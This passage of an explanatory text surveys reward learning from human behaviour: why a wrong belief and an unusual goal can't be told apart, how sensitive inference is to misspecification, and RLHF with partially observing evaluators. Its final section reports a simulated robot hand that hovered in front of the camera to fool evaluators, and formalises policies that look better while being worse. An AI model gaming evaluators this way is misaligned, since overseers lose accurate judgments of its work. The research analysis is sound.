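The method needs a lot of labelled data, though. On a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the arm only circled around a wrong position, the score fell from 0.78 with the full training set to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. Gaps in the labelled states sometimes produced rewards with false peaks, which the trained policy exploited. The demonstrators in these experiments were all programs, and the labels came from simulators. With human teachers, someone would first have to find out what each teacher really wanted.

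It is also hard to guarantee that behaviour will stay the same when it depends on beliefs, because people find things out. If the council takes down the old notice and the doubters start using the bridge, nearly everyone still on the road will dislike the bridge by 7.2 minutes. The learner, trained on last year's walkers, will still predict 1.44 and send them over the bridge.

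## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a wrong belief from an unusual goal

Suppose a learner knew exactly what the walker would do in every possible situation, so that watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It still could not deduce what she wants without assuming something about how her wants lead to her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this. It also argues that a preference for simple explanations, the usual remedy in machine learning, does not solve the problem.

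### Any goal fits any behaviour

The proof models a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how the person acts on the reward, including false beliefs, poor foresight and bad habits. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. With this planner, the walker takes the road whether she wants to get home quickly, stay out all night or count pigeons. Acting cautiously does not protect a machine from this ambiguity either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-workers about regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. For any policy the machine might follow, there is a reward function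 under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the machine cannot rule that one out.

Most of these planners are absurd, but choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour may not rule them out, because some absurd pairs are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples, shown here for a walker who always takes the road.

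| Planner | Reward | What the walker would be like | What a machine pursuing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She walks by reflex and wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, otherwise 0 | She wants only to do exactly what she does | Copy her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, otherwise 0 | She hates every step and always picks the worst | Anything except what she does |

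Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour gives a program for $\pi$. A few more short instructions turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs in the table. If the added instructions take at most $c$ bits in total for each pair, then each pair is at most $c$ bits more complex than the simplest.

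A similar argument covers the opposite of the true goal. Let $-p$ be the planner defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applied to $-R$, it returns $p(R) = \pi$, the same policy as before. The walker would then want a slow journey and be perfectly bad at getting one. This account adds only two minus signs to the description. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the reflex account takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself.

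### How much the simplicity argument proves

The theorem holds only for programming languages in which those instructions are short. In a language designed for the purpose, the program for the true pair could be a single "0". The theorem also shows only that the pairs are nearly tied in program length. The standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for every extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about a thousand to one. If the true pair were the simplest of all, it might still be much more probable than the others.

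Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account of a person is far from the simplest. It has to record which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that people have thought about the problem for thousands of years without finding a formula for separating wants from errors.

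These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complicated. They are weaker evidence that something simpler would produce the same behaviour, since human behaviour is complicated too. Describing what people really want and how they really reason might be the most compact way to generate that behaviour. The reversed goal is harder to dismiss, because the theorem shows that its description length is within $c$ bits of the true one's, and either could be shorter.

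### Two sensible explanations

A learner can infer the opposite of a person's real goal even if it assumes that the person plans sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is a good choice for either one, given the matching belief about Bob's cards.

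The walker's choices are ambiguous in the same way, because every combination of doubt ($q$) and dislike ($d$) on the line $8q + d = 7.2$ fits them. One such combination, $q = 1$ and $d = -0.8$, describes a walker who is certain that the bridge is closed and slightly enjoys the approach to it.

For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to know where on the line she is. If a one-way barrier added a minute to the start of the bridge route, every pair implies that she would take the road on 98.5% of evenings. The pairs give different results when a change affects how much her belief matters. Suppose the council builds a path from the foot of the bridge to the road, so that her journey takes 6 minutes instead of 10 when she finds the bridge closed. A closed bridge now adds 4 minutes to her journey instead of 8. The table shows how often she would take the road.

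| Explanation | Before the path | After the path | When she can see that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only ($q = 0.9$, $d = 0$) | 96% | 40% | 2% |
| Some of each ($q = 0.45$, $d = 3.6$) | 96% | 80% | 40% |
| Dislike only ($q = 0$, $d = 7.2$) | 96% | 96% | 96% |

If the learner sees her take the road on 80% of evenings after the path opens, it has a second equation:

$$8q + d = 7.2, \qquad 4q + d = 5.4.$$

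Subtracting one from the other gives $4q = 1.8$, so $q = 0.45$ and $d = 3.6$. Watching her when the bridge is visibly open is even simpler, because $q$ is then zero and her choices depend only on $d$. Reddy and colleagues' training on several tasks also relied on the same beliefs having different effects in each.

The two situations need to differ substantially. With a hundred evenings of each, the learner's estimate of $q$ has a standard error of about 0.14. If the path had reduced the time lost to a closed bridge only from 8 minutes to 7, the standard error would be about 0.67, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

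The equations also hold only if $q$ and $d$ stay the same. Builders at the foot of the bridge might make her think that it has reopened, and a prettier route might reduce her dislike. If both change, there are four unknowns but still only two equations. The learner has also assumed that $\beta$, the reliability of her choices, is 1. It could check this by lengthening the road by a minute while the bridge is visibly open, since the log-odds of her taking the road would fall by $\beta$. But that check assumes that an extra minute on the road matters to her as much as a minute anywhere else.

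### Learning a person's biases instead of assuming them

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues investigated whether a learner could discover how people plan by watching them in thousands of situations. Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that this is impossible without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed goal, because someone can fail at everything in the same way everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

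Each assumption led to an algorithm. Both algorithms represent the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate step-by-step planning. One trains the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind another 1,000. The other, which has no known rewards, first trains the network to imitate an optimal agent in simulation, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together until they fit 8,000 policies from the real demonstrator.

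The demonstrators were programs that moved around 14-by-14 grids, where a move sometimes slipped sideways. Two of them had false beliefs about the dynamics. The overconfident one overestimated the chance of a move's most likely result and walked too close to danger, while the underconfident one underestimated it and took long detours. The table shows the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. In the first two columns of results, the network learned a fixed, often wrong model of the demonstrator.

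| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann-rational | Learned from known rewards | Started as optimal, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

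Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. For the demonstrators with false beliefs, it beat the better of the two by at most about two points. Its advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which assumption would be better. The largest gains came from demonstrators that discounted the future hyperbolically and acted noisily.

These grids only mildly test how well a learner handles false beliefs. A demonstrator that misjudges the risk of slipping usually still heads for the best square, and a learner that finds this square can do well without understanding the route. In the bridge example, someone who doubts the bridge takes the same route as someone who dislikes it, but the learner should respond differently to each.

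Shah and colleagues also tried the second algorithm without its initial training on an optimal agent. Acting on the inferred rewards then earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the versions without this training predicted behaviour better. With an optimal demonstrator, they predicted 72% of its actions in grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64% for the version with the training. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point, because the learner had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour well, even though the reward was almost useless.

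The neural network planner also lowered scores. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation of optimal planning, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98%. The exact calculation also scored 97.5% for the overconfident demonstrator, even though it assumed correct beliefs. Shah and colleagues concluded that imprecise planning lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. But the exact calculation scored under 9% when the overconfident demonstrator also acted noisily, so which effect is larger depends on the demonstrator. Schwarzer and colleagues later reached near-maximum scores on this benchmark with a method that learns from known rewards without a network planner, which suggests that the planner was the main obstacle.

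### The economists' version

Economists reached the same problem from another direction. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person makes a series of choices with later consequences, and the economist infers the rewards behind them to predict what a new tax or price would do. Rawat and Rust explain why the data fall short. Choice probabilities reveal only differences in value between actions:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

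with values measured in units that make $\beta = 1$. Behind these differences lie the rewards, the person's beliefs about the dynamics and the discount factor. Take the grid of 49 squares and four buttons from Reddy and colleagues' experiments. By Rawat and Rust's count, behaviour supplies 147 numbers and the model has 9,752 unknowns, nearly all of them beliefs.

Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations. They estimate how often each event really follows each action and use those frequencies as people's beliefs, so the beliefs are no longer unknown. Under this assumption, dislike alone explains the walker's behaviour, which is the wrong explanation for someone who has read an old notice.

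Even then, identifying the rewards requires further assumptions. Economists usually assume a discount factor and, in each state, choose an "anchor" action whose reward they treat as known. One study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for stopping at zero and estimated the appeal of the next chapter relative to that. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about new circumstances can fail.

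Rawat and Rust illustrate this with the reward function $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. It reproduces the observed choices exactly because it rewards people for doing what they already do, like the second absurd pair above. For the walker, it gives about −0.04 for the road and −3.2 for the bridge. It would predict the same choices even after someone told her that the bridge was open.

Experiments can provide information that would otherwise have to be assumed. Rawat and Rust cite Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch, who proved that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the rewards up to an added constant. Adding the new path by the bridge is a similar idea, but there we have to infer a belief as well. Rawat and Rust also cite Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, who showed that with limited data the error depends on how different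 the environments are, as it does at the bridge.

Economists can also infer beliefs from known rewards. In the study of professional tennis servers, the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. They could then estimate what the servers believed about each direction of serve, but only after restricting the form those beliefs could take.

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. If the walker says in a survey that she is 90% sure the bridge is closed, her choices imply no dislike. The survey gives the learner $q$ without observing her in a second situation, and it lets researchers test rational expectations instead of assuming them. But any error in her answer causes an error in the inferred goal. If she says 70% when she acts on 90%, the learner infers a dislike of 1.6 minutes that she doesn't have. Her answer is also behaviour,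 so it reveals $q$ only if the learner assumes that she knows her own beliefs and reports them honestly.

### How modest the assumptions can be

People often agree when they judge one another's motives, which suggests that the assumptions needed in practice are modest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and think people can agree because they share *normative assumptions*, which are ideas about which goals are likely and what conduct is reasonable. In their view, nobody could have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

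Assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want is enough to rule out the pigeon-counter and the walker who hates every step. Shah and colleagues' results show how much reward learning depends on this assumption. But when the teacher is mistaken, it favours the wrong explanation. A walker who strongly dislikes the bridge is acting sensibly in the world as it is, while one who doubts the bridge is wasting 4 minutes a night. A learner that assumes competence will therefore infer the dislike. To infer the doubt, it needs an assumption specifically about beliefs, such as that people don't know about things they couldn't see, or that a belief held one evening lasts until the next.

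Comparing what people do with what they approve of may help distinguish a wrong belief from an unusual goal. In a comment on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020), Sammy Martin suggested that actions and approval reflect the same preferences but different biases, so differences between them would expose the biases. This works for the walker only if she judges completed journeys. If she were asked to approve a plan to cross the bridge, she would refuse because of the same false belief that keeps her on the road.

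Even an observer who knows the goal of a person or machine cannot work out everything it believes from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows its goal and sees how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure, and the AI's beliefs match these results. Some new patients also take a drug that corrects their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier results equally well but differ about these patients. In one model, the second treatment succeeds for 80% of them and the first for 20%. In the other, the second succeeds for 40% and the first for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose. The observer can calculate only that the AI must believe the second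 treatment's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than the first's. Such ranges tend to be narrower when the new circumstances were already common in the earlier data.

The remaining hope is that a learner could pick up people's normative assumptions from examples. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled cases of beliefs, preferences and biases would be enough for an algorithm to learn the categories. It could then use everything people have written about their motives, from psychology papers to novels. Without first learning the categories, the algorithm would have only more behaviour to interpret, and it could treat all of this writing as words chosen for their effect, like a dishonest politician's speech.

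In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong thinks that anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias. An algorithm might then label the examples correctly but mislabel unfamiliar cases. A more intelligent algorithm would have the same problem, because the data would contain no evidence that it had separated the categories incorrectly.

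## How far a slightly wrong model of the teacher distorts the learned reward

A learner that allows for false beliefs has to assume what the teacher believes, and the assumption will rarely be exactly right. For the walker, a small error does little harm. If she acts on 90% confidence that the bridge is closed and the learner assumes 88%, the learner infers a dislike worth $8 \times 0.02 = 0.16$ minutes that she doesn't have.

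Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study *misspecification*, an error in the learner's model of how the teacher's behaviour depends on the reward. They ask whether a mostly accurate model generally gives a mostly accurate reward. If it does, misspecification may be manageable. If a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. There are theorems supporting both answers.

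### When a model of the teacher is robust

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of the teacher as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner. The teacher really follows some other function $g$. A learner with unlimited data sees the policy $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains it under its own model:

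$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The model is *robust* to the error if this equation guarantees that $R_h$ and $R^*$ are equivalent. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

The Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust to errors about how the teacher chooses, whereas a model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any. A wrong value of $\beta$ only rescales the learned reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model also works for any teacher who takes the best actions most often and has some chance of taking any other action.

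But "best" here means best under the dynamics that the learner attributes to the teacher. If the learner is at all wrong about the dynamics the teacher has in mind, or about the teacher's discount factor $\gamma$, none of the standard models can guarantee even that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

### Moving reward between outcomes

The proof relies on a change to the reward that a teacher's behaviour cannot reveal. Let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the state, the action and the next state. Under dynamics $\tau$, $R_2$ is an *$S'$-redistribution* of $R_1$ if, for every state and action,

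$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R_2(s,a,s') - R_1(s,a,s')\big) = 0.$$

Redistribution moves reward from one possible outcome of an action to another while keeping the action's average reward under the dynamics $\tau$ the same. Someone who believes the dynamics are $\tau$ will therefore act identically on the original and redistributed rewards. Under any other dynamics, the averages can differ.

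In this version of the example, a drawbridge replaces the walker's footbridge. It is up on 10% of evenings, but she thinks it is up on 11%. As before, the journey takes 10 minutes if the bridge is up, 2 if it is down, and 6 by the road. She expects the bridge route to take 2.88 minutes on average, but it actually takes 2.80.

Now give her a very odd taste. Finding the bridge up is worth 890 minutes to her, and finding it down costs her 110. By her own beliefs this cancels out exactly:

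$$0.11 \times 890 - 0.89 \times 110 = 0.$$

She therefore behaves just like a walker who cares only about time. At the real frequencies, however, the taste makes the bridge worse by 10 minutes:

$$0.10 \times 890 - 0.90 \times 110 = -10.$$

Under her true reward, the penalty is 12.8 minutes for trying the bridge and 6 minutes for taking the road. A learner that assumes she knows the real frequency can explain her behaviour with a dislike of 0.08 minutes, and will then advise her to try the bridge. An error of one percentage point in its model of her beliefs can therefore leave her worse off by 6.8 minutes a night.

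The learned reward can be badly wrong even if the teacher's belief is only slightly wrong. If she believes the bridge is up with probability $q$, her reward for trying it could include a term worth $(1-q)k$ when it is up and $-qk$ when it is down. She expects this term to average zero, so it doesn't affect her behaviour. But if the real probability is $p$, the term changes the real expected value of trying the bridge by $k(p-q)$. Unless $p$ and $q$ are equal, a large enough $k$ makes this change as large as you like.

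Correcting the learner's figure to 11% would not help either. Her behaviour would then perfectly fit both the reward with the odd taste and the one without it, yet the best real-world route differs between them. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, when the teacher's beliefs differ from reality, even a perfect model of those beliefs cannot guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies unless the learner also knows something about what kind of reward to expect.

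### A distance between reward functions

Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is a strict test, and Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct dynamics would "presumably" lead to similar policies. They returned to this point in a second paper, for which they needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because doubling every reward moves the function a long way without changing any decision. It also places a tiny reward function close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

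Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC distance instead (the name is short for "standardised reward comparison"). The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all the versions of a reward that differ from it only by redistribution or by *potential shaping*, which moves reward earlier or later in a trajectory without changing the ranking of policies. Keep the smallest version.
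2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward under which every policy is equally good is 0.5 away from any reward under which some policies are better than others. Two rewards whose standardised versions are at right angles, and so are unrelated, are about 0.71 apart. The distance also limits how much someone could lose, by one reward's standard, by making a change of policy that the other reward favours. The largest such loss, as a share of the range of possible returns, always lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

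If the learner's assumed dynamics differ from the teacher's by any amount, however small, the learner cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one under this measure. This holds for every model of behaviour in which actions depend on their expected reward and not on how that reward is split between outcomes, which includes nearly all sensible models.

A preference can even reverse, as in a grid where the teacher expects to slip. The teacher expects that pressing "right" will lead to a move straight right, diagonally up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any rightward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves, so the teacher behaves identically under both. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours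 going right and the second favours going left.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can be enough to distort the learned reward badly. People with opposite but very faint preferences both act almost at random, so a slight error in the observed behaviour can make one look like the other. Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large in ways that don't affect the teacher's choices and still contain only a faint preference.

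These are all worst-case results. One bizarre pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, even if the learner would do well on nearly all others. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards might restore the guarantee, provided that the true reward is still among them.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. Their reward function has parameters $\theta$, and the learner picks the values that make the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the learner's model of the teacher by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the assumed and real policies agree and grows when the teacher often takes actions to which the model assigns low probability.

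In Hong and colleagues' example of the worst case, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The reward is higher for large numbers when $\theta$ is near 1, and for small numbers when $\theta$ is near 0. The learner sees one action, the number 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But $\theta$ is actually near 0, and the demonstrator fits the assumed model except that, at such low values of $\theta$, they irrationally favour numbers extremely close to 1. The favoured interval is so narrow that it barely changes the policy, yet it contains the only action the learner saw. Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any model and any set of data with continuous actions, however small the permitted divergence. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

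Their positive result needs two assumptions. There must be a single best-fitting reward, and the policies must be *strongly log-concave*. This means that if you plot the log-probability of any action against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount $c > 0$. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again later. Then

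$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi) \big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one, $\pi^*$ is the teacher's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner would expect from the true reward, and the average on the right covers the states the teacher visits. So the squared error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

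If the walker's dislike of the bridge is the only unknown, $c$ is roughly the probability that she takes the road times the probability that she doesn't. When she takes the road 96% of the time, $c$ is about 0.04, so the bound multiplies the model's error by about 50. At 99.9%, the multiplier would be about 2,000. The guarantee is therefore weaker for very predictable teachers, because tiny differences in how often they deviate imply large differences in what they want.

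For a teacher with false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \Vert \tilde\pi)\big] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total gap between the next-state probabilities the teacher believes in and those the learner assumes. In the paper's gridworld, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and $\gamma = 0.98$, the factor in front of $\Delta_P$ is 100,000. The bound shows that the error vanishes as the learner's model of the teacher improves, but it is far too loose to determine how accurate that model has to be.

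The experiments were more encouraging than these constants. On three grids, a simulated demonstrator underestimated the 30% chance of slipping and headed past lava to a distant goal, despite a safer stopping place nearby. The learner had to infer how much the goal was worth, and small divergences led to small errors. The same held in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position and the demonstrator misjudged the engines' power.

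Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players didn't account properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner modelled the players as a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and the imitation policy, and its estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the imitation policy's share grew. This was a favourable test, because increasing that share moves the model directly towards the players' real behaviour. Correcting one bias while missing another doesn't guarantee that. The unknown reward was also a single number in every experiment.

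A learner still can't safely ignore false beliefs and other biases altogether. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), reward inference was much worse when the learner wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational teacher than when it knew the teacher's type of irrationality. One simulated teacher looked only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward because it never saw the distant one. The learner concluded that the distant reward could not be much better.

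### An expert in a different world

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a mismatch that looks similar on paper. Their expert acts in an environment whose dynamics really do differ from the learner's, as when a self-driving car learns from someone who drove a different car. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state and looks for a policy that visits them equally often in its own environment. Compared with a learner whose expert shared its environment, it loses at most

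$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

in expected return, where $|R|_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $d$ is the largest total difference between the two environments' next-state probabilities.

A three-state example shows where the loss comes from. One action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. In the expert's world, the good action leads to the bad state with probability $\epsilon$, while in the learner's world it never does. The learner sees the expert end up in the bad state a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, and can match this only by sometimes choosing the bad action.

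Viano and colleagues address this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent who sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. If the opponent does this with probability $\epsilon$, its moves account for all the expert's bad endings, so the learner can choose the good action every time and the loss disappears. On small grids where up to 20% of the expert's moves were random, the standard learner got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust one stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. The robust learner was sometimes slightly worse when the expert's world had little noise. The main results also use the best of four opponent strengths, and a designer who didn't know the expert's dynamics would have to guess which strength to use.

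This expert has correct beliefs about its own world. The walker, however, is wrong about the world she shares with the learner, so the mismatch between them is zero by Viano and colleagues' measure. A learner that matched her visits would copy her mistake and take the road on 96% of evenings.

### When the learner is the one who is wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider comparisons instead of demonstrations, and put the error in the learner's own view of events. Like the student looking for lunch, the learner cannot see the full state and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, but it uses an imperfect model of the dynamics and of its observations. It then fits a reward to people's comparisons of trajectories, based on the states it thinks each trajectory passed through. The evaluators' choices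 follow the correct probabilities.

An error in the model distorts the learner's probabilities at every step, and old distortions carry over into new ones. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the expected distortion after $t$ steps by

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\, c_b,$$

where $c_b$ is the distortion that one step can add, and $\alpha$ limits how much of it survives to the next step. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the total never exceeds twice $c_b$, and if $\alpha = 0.9$ it never exceeds ten times $c_b$.

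The bound requires $\alpha < 1$, which holds only if the influence of past states fades quickly. When observations nearly reveal the state, the next-state probabilities from any two starting states must overlap by more than 75%. A bridge that never reopens after closing doesn't meet this condition, because an open bridge and a closed one lead to different states.

The error in the learned reward has three parts, which come from the limited number of comparisons, the learner's wrong model of the teacher, and a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first part.

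### Why the results are compatible

Hong and colleagues' bound and Skalse and Abate's impossibility result both apply to a teacher whose beliefs about the dynamics differ slightly from what the learner assumes. The drawbridge example shows how both can be true. If the learner allows for a separate feeling about each of the two outcomes, it can infer only their average from her behaviour. Many pairs of feelings then fit equally well, so the log-probability of her actions is flat in one direction, which makes $c$ zero and Hong and colleagues' bound useless. If the only unknown is a general dislike of the bridge, the log-probability has a clear peak, and a small error in her beliefs shifts that peak only a little.

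Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues, arguing that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in real problems and that it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues accept that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

The apparent size of the distortion also depends on how it is measured. STARC distance ignores a reward's overall scale, so a taste worth 890 minutes can far outweigh the walker's interest in getting home. Viano and colleagues measure how much return the learner loses, and their bound includes the size of the largest reward. A small mismatch can still cause a large loss when that reward is huge, so the two results agree about such cases.

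This suggests that a learner needs to know a limit on how strong the walker's hidden taste can be. If her feelings about finding the drawbridge up or down are worth no more than 10 minutes either way, they can change the real value of trying the bridge by only about 0.11 minutes. The limit has to be relative to something else she cares about, here how much she minds losing a minute. Capping all rewards would not help, because the learner could shrink them all together and keep the same ranking of policies.

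Such limits are plausible for a walk home, but people sometimes care enormously about one rare outcome. For example, a patient considering an operation with a 1% risk of paralysis might believe the risk is 2%. If the learner assumes that the patient knows the true figure, it will infer that the patient dreads paralysis twice as much as they really do.

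## Human feedback when evaluators see only part of what happened

In an early test of RLHF, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned instead to stop between the camera and the ball, which made evaluators watching the video think it was holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case and how the researchers addressed it, by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

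The evaluators knew what they wanted and understood how hands and balls behave, but were wrong only about what had happened. The learner's own behaviour caused their false belief, whereas the walker's came from an old notice and stayed the same whatever the learner did. The evaluators' mistake is more dangerous because training searches for whatever behaviour scores best, and behaviour that misleads evaluators into overrating it scores well.

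### What the learner infers from a partial view

Lang and colleagues built a general model of such cases. A trajectory $\xi$ produces a recording $O(\xi)$, such as a video or a log file, and the evaluator sees only the recording. Several trajectories can produce the same one. After seeing a recording $o$, the evaluator assigns each trajectory $\xi'$ a probability $B(\xi' \mid o)$ of being what happened. These probabilities can be sensible or foolish, as long as they add up to one. The evaluator still cares about the real events, and so scores a recording by the average return of the trajectories that might lie behind it. This average is the *observation return*:

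$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid O(\xi))\, G(\xi').$$

Evaluators compare recordings by the Boltzmann formula, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. The standard learner assumes that they saw everything, so it mistakes the observation return for the true one. Unlimited comparisons give it $G_{\text{obs}}$ for every trajectory, up to an added constant. It then trains a policy to maximise apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when the evaluator wants true value, $J$:

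$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)\big], \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\big[G(\xi)\big].$$

Here is how this could happen with the robot hand, using invented numbers. Suppose holding the ball is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A real attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise visibly drops it. Hovering in front of the ball never fails, and on camera it looks exactly like a successful grasp. Evaluators who see that picture are 80% sure the hand is holding the ball. The real attempt then has a true value of 0.6 and an apparent value of $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Hovering has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 0.8.

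More suspicious evaluators would not help. If they were only 1% sure that the hand was holding the ball, hovering would look worth 0.01 and the real attempt only 0.006. Lang and colleagues use a three-action example with the same structure to prove that ordinary RLHF sometimes can't produce the right policy, whatever evaluators choose. If evaluators prefer the ambiguous picture to a dropped ball, the learner does best by hovering, which produces that picture every time. If they prefer the dropped ball, it does best by dropping the ball on purpose. The white lines worked because they made a grasp and a hover look different.

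### Looking better while being worse

A trajectory's *overestimation error* is the amount by which the evaluator scores it too high, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which the evaluator scores it too low:

$$E^+(\xi) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) - G(\xi)\big), \qquad E^-(\xi) = \max\big(0,\; G(\xi) - G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)\big).$$

Write $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$ for the averages of these errors over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

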